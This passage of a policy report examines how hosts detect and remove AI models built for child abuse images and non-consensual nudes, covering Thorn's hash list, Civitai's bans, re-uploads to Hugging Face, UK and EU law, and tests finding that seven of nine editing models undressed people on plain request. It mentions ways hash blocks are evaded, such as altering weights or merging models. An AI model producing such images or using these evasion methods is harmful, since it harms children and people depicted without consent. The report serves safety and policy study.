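A median of zero means that most sites were already gone when the researchers first checked. Child abuse sites lasted 30 days on average, over 150 times as long as the phishing sites that the company knew about. This was true even though child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere and no law sets out how to complain about phishing.

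Moore and Clayton attribute the difference to incentives. A bank loses money while a fake site is up, so it contacts the host directly, in any country, and keeps asking. At that time, the IWF approached only British hosts and passed other reports to foreign police forces or hotlines, which had less reason to hurry and often had to forward them again. Police also care more about catching offenders than about removing a page quickly, and may want to collect evidence first.

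The pharmacies provide the best evidence for this explanation. Like some phishing gangs, they evaded removal by rapidly switching their sites between hijacked computers. On average, phishing sites that did this lasted 96 hours and the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long, so the technique alone can't explain the pharmacies' survival. The evidence from child abuse image sites is less clear, because the researchers didn't know how those sites were hosted.

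In 2018 Project Arachnid sent some of its notices through regional organisations, and its median removal time was five days. In 2019 it began writing directly to hosts, and the median fell to one day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection attributes the drop to the change of route, but its staff were also gaining experience and the mix of hosts changed, so this is only a partial test of whether direct notices work faster. The Oak Foundation (2023) argues that publishing each company's response times has also made removal faster.

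The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to shared lists. The researchers learned of the 155 missed phishing sites from other organisations' lists, so those organisations already had the addresses. The missed sites were 39 per cent of the total but accounted for about 95 per cent of the hours that all the sites spent online. If the other organisations had shared the addresses, the company could probably have had most of the missed sites removed within hours. Some may have been harder to remove for other reasons, but hosts generally acted promptly once they received a request.

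Removal wasn't always permanent in either field. Images reappeared on 41 per cent of the child abuse sites within 24 weeks. Over the same length of time, criminals broke back into about 22 per cent of the hijacked computers used for phishing, often because the owner had deleted the fake page without fixing the security hole.

### What a delay costs

Whether a two-day delay matters depends on how quickly people lose interest in a post. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu relate the delay to the post's half-life, the time it takes to receive half of all the attention it will ever get. Their full model treats sharing as a chain reaction in which each post can set off others, but a simpler version requires only the half-life.

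Suppose a post gets A views an hour at first and the rate halves every h hours. After t hours the rate is A × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>. Adding up the views over all future time gives a total of Ah/ln 2, or about 1.44 × A × h. Starting the sum at hour T instead gives the same total multiplied by 2<sup>−T/h</sup>. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the share of views that removal after T hours prevents:

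share prevented = 2<sup>−T/h</sup>

Removal after one half-life prevents half the exposure, and removal after two prevents a quarter.

Facebook data provide a realistic value of h. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied posts from around the time of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and found that 90 per cent of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. If a tenth remains after 30 hours, then 2<sup>−30/h</sup> = 0.1, which makes h about 9 hours. The second column below uses that figure. The third describes an imaginary file that people keep downloading for months, at a rate that halves every 90 days.

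| Removed after | Share of views prevented, post | Share of downloads prevented, file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | almost 100% |
| 24 hours | 16% | 99% |
| 48 hours | 2.5% | 98% |
| 7 days | almost 0% | 95% |
| 42 days | almost 0% | 72% |

T is measured from the time of posting, so if a victim finds the post after three days and the host then takes its full 48 hours to remove it, removal prevents about 0.01 per cent of the views. For the slowly downloaded file, removal after the same five days would still prevent 96 per cent of the downloads.

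Facebook began deleting older posts nearly a week after the Capitol attack, and Goldstein and colleagues estimate that the deletions prevented less than 1 per cent of the engagement those posts would otherwise have received.

Truong and colleagues reached a similar but milder conclusion by simulating a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal within nine hours on average eliminated at least 95 per cent of the illegal material in circulation. An average delay of one day cut views by about 60 per cent, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference. The formula gives only 16 per cent for a delay of exactly one day. An average of one day includes many posts removed within hours, and allowing for this raises the formula's figure to about 35 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from different assumptions about how posts circulate.

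Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases, and suggest making doubtful posts less visible while platforms investigate. The formula supports this for fast-moving posts, because hiding one for its first two days would prevent almost all the exposure even if the final decision took a week.

The formula covers only one address. If ten copies of a picture attract equal attention, removing one after an hour prevents at most 9.3 per cent of the total views, and less if people move to the other nine. The formula also does not count what happens after a download. Removing the file in the third column after 42 days stops 72 per cent of the downloads, but the other 28 per cent have already put copies on other people's computers, which is a particular problem with model weights.

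If downloads of a harmful model do decline slowly, a host could spend a week examining the file and still prevent about 95 per cent of the downloads it might have prevented by removing it immediately. The host would do better to use that time to confirm what the model does and block re-uploads than to try to remove it within two hours. A model that gets most of its downloads in the first days after release would be more like the Facebook post, and so might an agent's attack, which can be over before anyone detects it.

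## Thorn's hash list of AI models built to produce abuse images

At least two companies have set up systems to block AI models by hash, much as platforms block photographs. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, checked models against a shared list from Thorn, the charity that also supplies hashes of abuse images. Civitai, a model host, keeps its own list. Both schemes are small, and most of the public evidence about them comes from the companies' answers to Thorn's surveys.

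### What is on the list

In April 2024 Thorn and the non-profit group All Tech Is Human launched Safety by Design, a set of child-safety commitments for AI companies. Thorn (2025) names eleven signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised, among other things, to remove models built specifically to produce child sexual abuse material and to report on their progress.

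Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the technical paper behind the commitments, sorts image models into categories:

| Category | What the model does | Advice to model hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot generate child abuse images | No restriction |
| 2a | Can generate them when explicitly asked | Host only with safeguards |
| 2b | Generates them without being explicitly asked | Host only with safeguards |
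| 2c | Somebody optimised it specifically to generate them | Do not host |

The safeguards might be changes to the model itself, or a host can let people use the model only on its own servers, where the host can filter requests and nobody can download the weights.

For models in category 2c, the paper recommends that hosts and social platforms use cryptographic hashes to find and remove the files, and that search engines remove links to them. Thorn provides a collection of these hashes on request and warns that it covers only some existing models.

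These hashes are cryptographic, so a host doesn't need a reviewer to confirm that an upload is the listed file. Any mistake must come from the decision to list it.

It is unclear which models are on the list. Thorn's paper describes hashes of models in category 2 as a whole, but Invoke described a list of models that Thorn had verified as optimised for abuse, which means category 2c only. The paper advises hosts to refuse 2c models outright but to allow the others with safeguards, so if the list mixes them, a host needs to know each entry's category before it can choose the right response.

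### Invoke's zero matches

Invoke offered a hosted service, which ran models on Invoke's servers, and an open-source version that people ran on their own computers. Users of either could add models made by others. Invoke said that both versions automatically blocked models on Thorn's list, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report on the commitments. When Thorn added entries, Invoke also rechecked models already stored in the hosted service.

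Invoke joined the commitments in July 2024. The annual report covers the period to April 2025. By then, Invoke had blocked no uploads and removed no stored models because of the list, since no customer had uploaded a file that matched. But it had detected 3,302 prompts from people trying to make abuse images on its hosted service, and had reported them to NCMEC.

Zero matches could mean that nobody uploaded a listed model, or that somebody uploaded an altered copy. The figure is also hard to interpret because Invoke did not say how many models it had checked. If customers had uploaded 300 models and none matched, the true share of listed models could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. With 30,000 uploads and no match, the upper limit would be 0.01 per cent.

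Someone who has an abuse model has good reason to avoid a commercial service that monitors prompts. Invoke's open-source version runs privately, and the company has no data on what people do with it. Anyone with some programming skill could delete the check from the code. Invoke acknowledged that it could not fully control how people used this version.

The hosted service, the only part of the scheme that had produced any figures, closed in October 2025 after Invoke's founding team joined Adobe. Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued* says that two developers now lead the open-source project, but it doesn't mention the list.

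### Civitai's internal list

Civitai has more to show for its list, probably because people use the site to distribute models. The process begins with a complaint:

1. A user reports a model. According to Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, the form demands more than the one for pictures, including evidence that the reported model really did generate the offending content.
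2. If Civitai verifies the problem, it removes the model and adds the file's hash to its list.
3. Software blocks later uploads of the same file.
4. A daily check compares stored models with the list and removes any copies.

According to its reports for July and October 2024, Civitai blocked new uploads of a banned file but did not look for copies it already hosted. By January 2025, it was running a daily check for those copies.

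The table shows Civitai's figures from the annual report and from Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024) and *Three-Month Progress Report #3* (2025). All are totals since April 2024, except for the monthly estimates.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models optimised for abuse and removed | 5–10 a month | 183 | 258 |
| Blocked attempts to upload such models | More than 400 | No figure | 380 |
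| Models taken down as capable of producing abuse images | 5–10 a month | 198 | 282 |
| Capable models that returned with safeguards | 1 | 15 | 15 |

Thorn did not audit these numbers. The running total of blocked uploads fell from more than 400 to 380 between the two reports. A running total can't fall, so one of the figures must be wrong or the two must count different things. Civitai was changing its tracking system at the time, which may explain the drop.

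The removals of models optimised for abuse suggest that the daily check was useful. At five to ten a month, Civitai would have removed 30 to 60 models in the first six months. It removed at least 120 in the next three months and 75 in the three after that. This pattern would be expected if the new check first cleared out old copies and then had fewer left to find. However, the early figure is an estimate, so better record-keeping could explain part of the increase.

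The counts of removed models that were optimised to produce abuse images (258) and that were capable of producing them (282) probably overlap, because any optimised model is also capable. If the 282 include all 258, Civitai removed only 24 models for capability alone. That is very few, given that it hosted many models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model that Thorn considers capable of producing such images. In practice, Civitai seems to have removed models based on what they were made to do.

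The 380 blocked uploads are the best available evidence that exact matching has some use for models. Changing one number in the file would have defeated the match, yet people repeatedly tried to upload it unaltered. Some of the attempts may have come from one person trying again after a refusal. Nobody knows how many others altered a file first and succeeded.

Reviewing complaints takes a lot of work. Civitai received 13,156 user reports about models in connection with child abuse or exploitation, about 47 for every model it took down. Many of these reports may have been about the same models, so the ratio does not show how many were wrong.

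Civitai's list is internal, so it protects only Civitai. When Civitai reports an image to NCMEC, it names the model that generated the image if it knows it, but the report doesn't give other hosts a hash to block. If Civitai had added its hashes to a shared list, every participating host could have refused the same files without repeating the investigation.

### Verifying a model when the proof is illegal

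Asking a model for an abuse image can verify that it produces them, but a successful test creates one. Creating the image is a crime in Britain, and Thorn's paper advises companies elsewhere to consult a lawyer before trying such a test. Portnoff's conference slides, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2025), list legal ambiguity about these tests and a lack of standard test data among the main obstacles to assessing models.

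Testing by prompt can also show that a model is able to produce abuse images, but can't rule it out, because an untried prompt might work. Thorn has collected prompts and settings that make particular models produce abuse images. It advises companies to use them as evidence that a model belongs in category 2, but never to rule that out.

Verifying a 2c model requires evidence of what it was made for, which prompting the model cannot establish. The uploader may have advertised its purpose, or investigators may have found the training images. A hotline may already hold an illegal picture whose metadata names the model. Nobody has to generate a new image to obtain this evidence, but an uploader can remove much of it by writing an innocent description and stripping the metadata.

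Civitai relied heavily on evidence of this kind. Its software checked each model's tags, file names and sample pictures for signs of minors, and moderators acted on users' reports. Civitai admitted that without formal testing it might be slow to detect abusive models. In July 2024 it hoped to have a trial system for automatically testing uploads by the end of the year, but it lacked the hardware. The annual report published in October 2025 still described the trial as coming "later this year".

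Asking users for proof passes the legal risk to them. Suppose someone downloads an adapter from Civitai and suspects that its maker trained it on abuse images. Civitai asks for evidence that the adapter produced illegal content. If other users have already posted such pictures, the person can point to them. Otherwise, the person might have to generate an abuse image to complete the report, and could be prosecuted for it.

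Thorn suggests connecting the model to a classifier, so that the tester gets a score without rendering a picture. In its description of the hash list, Thorn doesn't explain whether it uses this method or how many people check an entry. A developer whose model was wrongly listed would find it hard to contest the entry, because producing harmless pictures, however many, wouldn't prove that the model was made for something else.

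### Britain's offence for image-generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating child abuse images or helping to create them. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition can cover a complete set of weights, an adapter or a website that runs a model for its customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

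The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce abuse images. Anna can lawfully possess an ordinary image model that could produce them, because nobody made or adapted it for that use. If Ben trains an adapter on photographs of a child in order to make abuse images, he commits the offence even before he generates a picture. If Carl knowingly downloads Ben's adapter, he also commits the offence, even though he didn't make or adapt it himself.

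Carl would have a defence if he could prove that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was. Someone who received the adapter without asking for it would also have a defence, provided they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. It describes the targets as offenders who optimise ordinary models, for instance by training them on abuse images or a particular child's likeness, and sometimes sell the results. The IWF found one anonymous webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. Such a page probably has no moderator to check a hash list, so criminal law may be the only practical way to act against its owner.

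The Act's wording is somewhat broader than the factsheet suggests, because it doesn't use the word "optimise" and it covers things that merely help to create abuse images. An adapter that only makes faces look younger has many innocent uses, but it could fall under the Act if its maker intended it for abuse. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent from advertisements, messages or training data, much as a verifier does before listing a hash.

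### What the offence asks of model hosts

The Act protects a host that stores a user's file without knowing that it is an image-generator, as long as the host promptly removes the file or blocks access once it knows. This protection covers any service available over the internet, which would include a site such as Civitai. Other exemptions cover companies that only transmit data or store it temporarily.

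This is a removal duty without a fixed deadline, and section 72 contains no duty to search. A host that finds a match using Thorn's list can hardly claim afterwards that it didn't know about the model, while one that never checks may keep its protection until somebody complains. The offence therefore gives hosts some reason not to check. The hash-matching duty under the Online Safety Act doesn't remove that reason, because it covers abuse images and not the models that make them.

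If Thorn's list includes models that are merely capable of producing abuse images, some listed files would not be illegal under section 72. A host could still remove them under its own rules, but it should not assume from a match that the uploader has committed a crime.

### Permission to test

Section 72 includes defences for people who handle an image-generator to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. A charity that verifies models might rely on the crime-prevention defence, but it would have to prove its case after being charged. The defence also applies only to the new offence, and running the model could still produce images that older laws forbid.

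The factsheet describes a more practical arrangement elsewhere in the Act, the Technology Testing Defence. It lets a minister permit relevant organisations to possess image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what a model can do. An organisation with permission would know before a test that it could lawfully hold the model. No one can benefit until a minister uses this power, and the factsheet names no approved organisation or starting date.

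The offence was not yet in force in late July 2026, according to the official text of the Act. The factsheet confirms that existing law covered AI-generated abuse images but not the models optimised to produce them.

### Built for abuse, or merely capable of it

Both Thorn's strictest category and the British offence depend on why somebody made a model, which can be hard to determine. Invoke told Thorn that it could not reliably distinguish models built expressly for "nudifying" from models that could do it but had been built for something else, because it lacked the necessary context, such as the maker's advertising. Its customers could add a name and description to a model, but they didn't have to.

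Two developers could each train a model to replace the clothing in photographs. One sells it to online shops as a virtual fitting room, while the other promises customers that they can undress their classmates. The two models might work in almost the same way, and a test might show that both can produce nudes. The developers' advertising would distinguish them, but Invoke received only the file, without any advertising.

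With a shared list, someone who has seen a model's advertisement can judge the model once and list its file's hash, so that companies that see only the file can still act. Thorn's list does this for models optimised to produce child abuse images, but Invoke reported no equivalent for nudifying models in general.

Civitai could read the advertisements because uploaders write them on its pages. At first it banned only tools advertised as able to undress real people in real photographs. Thorn objected that people use nudifying tools on children regardless of how the makers describe them, and by January 2025 Civitai had banned all tools designed for nudifying. Its moderators periodically search titles and descriptions for signs of these tools and had removed 19 by April 2025, but an uploader who avoids the obvious words may escape the search.

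Thorn's objection is a reason to judge models by what they can do, since a tool that predictably harms children does so whatever its maker's stated purpose. But a rule based on capability alone would affect many ordinary models. Thorn explains that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children, even if their training data contained no abuse images. Banning every model with this ability could remove much of the general-purpose software that artists and designers use. Thorn's compromise is to require safeguards for models with this ability and to ban those built for abuse.

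Merging models blurs this distinction further. Offenders combine a model intended to depict children with one intended for adult pornography to make abuse images. The merged model is plainly adapted for abuse, even though each original may be lawful. Because a simple merge takes a weighted average of the two models' weights, a slight change in the proportions produces a file that behaves almost identically but has an unrelated hash. Thorn suggests that the makers of merging tools, including Invoke, could restrict such combinations.

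Some nudifying services run their models on their own servers and never release them, so other companies have no file to hash. Meta has begun sharing signals about these services through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme.

### Who else uses the list

Thorn now publishes its progress reports annually instead of quarterly. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) announced the first annual update on 21 October 2025, but in August 2026 Thorn's website listed no report on any period after April 2025, so there are no newer figures from Civitai and no public count of the models on Thorn's list.

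The principles appear to have spread further than the list. McDowell (2026) says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the video-generation company Runway's approach closely aligns with the principles, and Thorn has extended them in a safety protocol with Britain's AI Security Institute. But a company can follow the principles without checking any model hashes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Metaphysic told Thorn that they host no models made by others, so they would have few uploads to compare with the list.

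The list is most useful to sites that host AI models. Thorn's 2024 paper lists Hugging Face as an author, but Hugging Face is not one of the eleven signatories, and there is no public sign that it uses the list. People can upload files to Hugging Face that Civitai has banned, unless Hugging Face detects them in some other way.

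## Models banned by Civitai and re-uploaded to Hugging Face

In the summer of 2025, users re-uploaded thousands of models to Hugging Face after Civitai had banned them. The models were adapters that reproduce the likeness of real people, mostly famous women, and people had used such adapters to make fake nudes. Civitai had identified every file by its SHA-256 hash, so Hugging Face could in principle have recognised exact copies and refused them. Instead, the uploaders used the hashes to help one another find the files.

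### The ban and the copying

Civitai had long prohibited explicit pictures of real people on its site, but it let users share models that could make them. In early 2025, payment companies began pressing it to change its rules. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes the first concessions: Civitai removed the "celebrity" tag from certain models and stopped showing pictures of real people among pornographic ones. The models stayed, and a woman who objected to a model of herself had to appeal for its removal.

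In May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people. It promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the files, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had started organising an archive earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change, and the announcement sped up their work. Hundreds of people joined the group's chat channel, and some shared software for copying models in batches.

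Wagner and Cetinic had compiled a spreadsheet of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted. Starting from that list, a 404 Media reporter had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face by July, under generic names that didn't identify the people depicted. The uploaders had restored roughly a tenth of the collection in about two months and were still adding to it.

A grace period is fair to uploaders who may have no other copy of their work, but Civitai could have closed downloads to everyone else on the day of the announcement. That would have slowed the copying, though it couldn't have recalled files that people already had. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 15 million downloads of nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly from Civitai, or about 430 downloads per model.

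### What the Zurich researchers recorded

Wagner and Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, used Civitai's public data interface to collect descriptions of what users had published between November 2022 and December 2024. Their dataset covers 40.6 million images and 231,252 models. Only 9,948 of the models could generate images on their own, and the rest were adapters.

Civitai flagged 33,804 adapters, or 15.27 per cent, as imitating real people. Many uploaders had disguised the person's name by replacing letters with similar-looking digits. The researchers reversed these substitutions, extracted the names with software and asked a language model to infer each person's profession and country. After they merged models of the same person and discarded unclear cases, 16,078 people remained. Actors were the largest group, and among women, pornography performers were the second largest. Others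 included YouTubers and Instagram users with little public profile. The language model may have misjudged some professions, but such errors wouldn't affect the count of flagged adapters.

The study predates the ban, so it counts far fewer models than Civitai later deleted. Users probably uploaded thousands more in early 2025, and Civitai may also have deleted models it had never flagged. If it did, a list compiled from the flags alone would have missed many of the files.

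The researchers also examined the 40,000 most downloaded items. Adapter files sometimes retain the captions of their training pictures. About half of the files with readable captions contained at least one sexual term, and 5.6 per cent contained terms for sexualised drawings or pictures of children. A verifier can use these captions as another clue to a model's purpose, but a weak one, because software wrote many of them using a vocabulary from an anime site.

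### A block list that became an index

Suppose Civitai deletes an adapter made to depict an actress, and a user posts the same file on Hugging Face under a meaningless name. A search there for the actress finds nothing. But the people re-uploading these models kept an index outside Hugging Face that listed each model's original name, its hash and the location of the new copy, so anyone who knew the hash could identify the file and find it.

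If Civitai had sent the hash to Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have used it to block the file despite its neutral name. A moderator could also have read Civitai's reasons for the ban.

Exact hash matching would probably have caught many of these copies. People who copy files in bulk have little reason to alter them, and a file is easier to identify if it keeps its original hash. But 404 Media didn't report comparing the copies with the originals, so the number of unaltered files is unknown. The copiers could also have responded to blocking by altering the files and adding the new hashes to their index. Only a fingerprint that survives editing would then have caught the copies.

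Keeping Civitai's hashes secret in May 2025 would not have worked, because they were already public. One ordinary use was to identify the model that made a picture, since the data attached to the picture could include the model's hash. A host can still keep its list of banned hashes confidential. If it publishes the list, people can use it with any index of copies to find the most objectionable files. Uploaders can also check in advance whether a file matches the list and alter it to avoid a match.

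This is a reason for hosts to share lists of banned models with each other but not with the public. Sending the hashes to other hosts before announcing the ban would also have helped, because they could have started blocking the models before people rushed to copy them.

Outsiders can't check a confidential list for mistakes, and GIFCT's database has the same drawback. Hosts could reduce the problem by telling uploaders when their own file matches, letting them appeal, and giving independent researchers access to the whole list. Wagner and Cetinic offer their data on request. The reporter's use of their spreadsheet shows that outsiders can scrutinise such a collection without anyone posting it online.

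### Why Hugging Face did not block the copies

Hugging Face had no shared list to check for these models. Thorn's list covers models that produce child abuse images, Civitai's list is internal, and StopNCII.org collects hashes of images rather than models. No organisation was responsible for verifying adapters that depict adults and sharing their hashes between hosts.

The two companies' rules also differed. Civitai had banned models of real people, whatever they were used for. Hugging Face banned sexual content "created without explicit consent", and 404 Media found nothing in its policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic read the policy as prohibiting such models unless the person has agreed. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* partly supports their reading, since it says the rules address consent to "how people's identities and expressions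 are represented". If informed readers disagree about what a rule covers, a moderator can't safely treat another host's ban as proof of a violation.

GitHub's more specific rule bans projects that are designed for making non-consensual intimate images or that encourage it. GitHub judges each project in context, including how the owner configures and markets it. Even this rule would be hard to apply to a file with a neutral name and no description, unless the host learned the file's history from someone else.

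Some of the models had lawful uses. Two of the re-uploaded adapters depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want them for satire. An adapter depicting an actress produces sexual pictures only if somebody asks for them or combines it with a pornographic base model. These are good reasons to review a match before removing the file, but weaker reasons to leave the whole collection online, because the vast majority of the models depicted famous women and many had filenames that paired them with a pornographic model.

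The law put little pressure on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published in July 2025, noted that Britain and the United States banned sharing non-consensual sexual images but had not explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers images but not the adapters that produce them. Payment companies had forced Civitai to act, but their pressure did not extend to Hugging Face.

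### Models as content and as tools

Hugging Face had faced a similar problem three years earlier. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai handled disputed models up to 2023. In one of its cases, a Swiss researcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a hateful discussion board on 4chan. He let it post there over 30,000 times and then published it on Hugging Face.

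Hugging Face had no content policy that applied. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if its maker added warnings and disabled the features for running it with one click. Staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and that researchers could also use it to study how to detect abusive speech.

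Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both content and a tool. It can contain material from its training data, which a host might judge as it would a document, but it can also produce things its maker never saw. They concluded that model hosts fell between platform law and AI law, and were in effect regulating themselves. The hosts relied on licences that forbid certain uses, restrictions on access, and automated filters, many of which worked poorly. A licence can forbid using an adapter to make fake nudes, but the host cannot see whether the person who downloads it obeys.

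### Removal one link at a time

In 2025, Hugging Face handled these models through ordinary notice and takedown. A spokeswoman told Transformer that the company was always looking for content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. When the journalists sent links to the models they had reviewed, Hugging Face removed some of them. It didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, whose accounts still offered many similar models.

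Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, describes one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Hugging Face had removed some or all of the earlier uploaders' files, but most of their accounts seemed to remain. Britain had by then passed a law against distributing such tools, but it was not yet in force.

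One would expect this pattern from a host that removes reported files but doesn't block re-uploads. A journalist can report 20 addresses in a day, while batch software can add hundreds. From outside, Hugging Face seems to treat other kinds of model similarly. In October 2026 it removed a model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks but left up others with comparable descriptions, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company didn't explain the difference.

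*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a small number of models, and that a few hosts distribute most of the variants. If those hosts enforced a rule together, casual users would find the models much harder to get, though determined users would still have other sources.

### Editing models that need no adapter

In July 2026 the European non-profit group AI Forensics published an investigation of a different route to the same pictures. Hugging Face lets users build "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model in their browser without installing anything. It had about 1.5 million of them. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report three tests:

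| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do Spaces filter what they produce? | A language model read the code of popular Spaces that output images or video | 3% checked their output, and none checked requests or uploaded pictures |
| Will the models undress a person? | The researchers gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture and one plain request | Seven complied |
| What do visitors ask for? | The researchers ran their own editing Spaces for a week and recorded requests without producing any images | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

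The first test found a filter in about 15 of nearly 500 Spaces, but it could have missed filters that ran outside the code, such as in another company's service that a Space relied on. The second test is more direct. The researchers used no tricks to get around safeguards, so the seven models evidently had no effective protection against even an undisguised request.

The third result is harder to generalise. Of the roughly 790 sexual requests, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent, or about 50, concerned a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 per cent share of sexual requests a minimum because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could overstate the share elsewhere. Because every visitor received an error message, someone determined to get a nude picture might have reworded the request several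 times, while someone who wanted to remove a background might have gone to another Space. The researchers deleted duplicate requests but didn't record accounts, so they can't say how many people were involved.

A hash list of banned adapters would not have stopped these editing tools, even if Civitai had shared all 50,000 hashes and Hugging Face had blocked every one. An adapter of an actress stores her likeness in its weights, so banning that file removes one means of imitating her. A general editing model takes the likeness from whatever photograph the user supplies, so one file works for anybody. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6 per cent of the requests that AI Forensics recorded, and most of the other requests concerned people for whom nobody would have needed to make an adapter.

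Hugging Face could add the editing models to a block list, but their makers didn't necessarily build them for abuse, and people also use them to restore old photographs. Over a quarter of the requests in the experiment were for ordinary edits of that kind. Blocking a model would stop those edits too, even though the fault is that the Space runs it without safeguards.

### Testing what a tool does

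Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan cited both statements from WIRED's reporting in a letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked the company to say by 20 August what it had tried and how many tools it had removed, but no public answer has appeared. In France, the High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

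AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes how it checks whether an editing tool returns a sexual picture that still shows the face in the original photograph. One program looks for nudity or other sexual content, and another measures how similar the two faces are. If the picture is sexual and the faces match, the tool can undress an identifiable person. The prototype found several such Spaces on Hugging Face.

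The test examines the model's behaviour, so it still works if someone renames the model or slightly changes its weights. It is also easier to run lawfully than a test for child abuse images, because the tester can use an invented adult face.

Bouchaud and Faddoul dispute the argument that nobody can moderate Spaces because users write the code themselves. They say that 83 per cent of the 55 editing Spaces then trending used the same software framework, which usually lets another program send requests. This is a good answer to the claim that automatic testing is impossible. It doesn't refute Hugging Face's narrower statement about filtering every request, because a host can inspect a tool once a week without reading what its visitors type.

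Like perceptual hashing, the prototype requires someone to choose a threshold, in this case for how similar two faces have to be. The test can miss degrading pictures in which the person stays clothed, and it doesn't cover tools that generate pictures of a celebrity from a name alone. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates. A Space's owner might also recognise the test photograph and refuse only that one, or switch models after passing, so a host would need to vary the pictures and repeat the test.

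After a positive result, the host still has to decide what to do. It could remove Spaces that advertise undressing and require the owners of general editing tools to add a filter by a deadline. Ready-made filters already exist, and most of the few Spaces that checked their output used one. But no filter can determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit, so a host that blocks every nude picture with a recognisable face will also stop adults from making such pictures of themselves.

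In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. It is due to take effect on 2 December. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the argument that the ban is misdirected because it targets apps, while the tools are on a model host. However, the rule on safeguards could apply to a general editing model. It is less clear who would have to add the safeguards when one person makes the model, another builds the Space and Hugging Face supplies the computers.

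## Recognising an altered copy of a model

Exact hashes could have stopped any unaltered adapters that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, but they miss altered copies, and people also alter models for ordinary reasons. A model fingerprint can identify an altered copy from its weights, internal activity or output. Several fingerprints work well in tests, but they mostly identify a model's ancestor, which doesn't show whether the model is harmful. Other researchers are trying to measure harmfulness directly.

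### How everyday handling changes the hash

Imagine that a host has listed a language model that somebody fine-tuned to write fraudulent messages. The model has seven billion weights and takes up about 15 gigabytes. People who have never heard of the list might do any of the following to it:

| Operation | Usual reason | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | To run the model in a different program | Rearranges the same numbers in the file |
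| Quantisation | To fit the model on a laptop | Rounds each number to fewer bits |
| Merging | To combine the skills of two models | Replaces each number with a weighted average |
| Further training | To add a language or a skill | Shifts many of the numbers slightly |

Converting a model to another format, quantising it, merging it with another model and training it further all produce a file with a new SHA-256 hash. Format conversion leaves the model's behaviour practically the same, and quantisation usually lowers its quality slightly. After merging or further training, the model may well still write fraudulent messages, although nobody can be sure without testing it.

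A copy's weights usually retain plenty of evidence of their origin. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, examined a quantised copy of Mistral-7B, a popular open-weight language model. The copy took up only 4.4 gigabytes and was in a different format from the original. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its weights scored 0.998 against the original's and 0.003 against those of an unrelated model of the same shape.

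### Comparing weights

That score is a cosine similarity. The software treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers, u and v, and calculates:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here is the calculation for imaginary models with four weights each:

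| Model | Weights | Similarity to the listed model |
|---|---|---|
| Listed model | 0.55, −0.28, 0.10, 0.79 | 1 |
| Quantised copy | 0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.999 |
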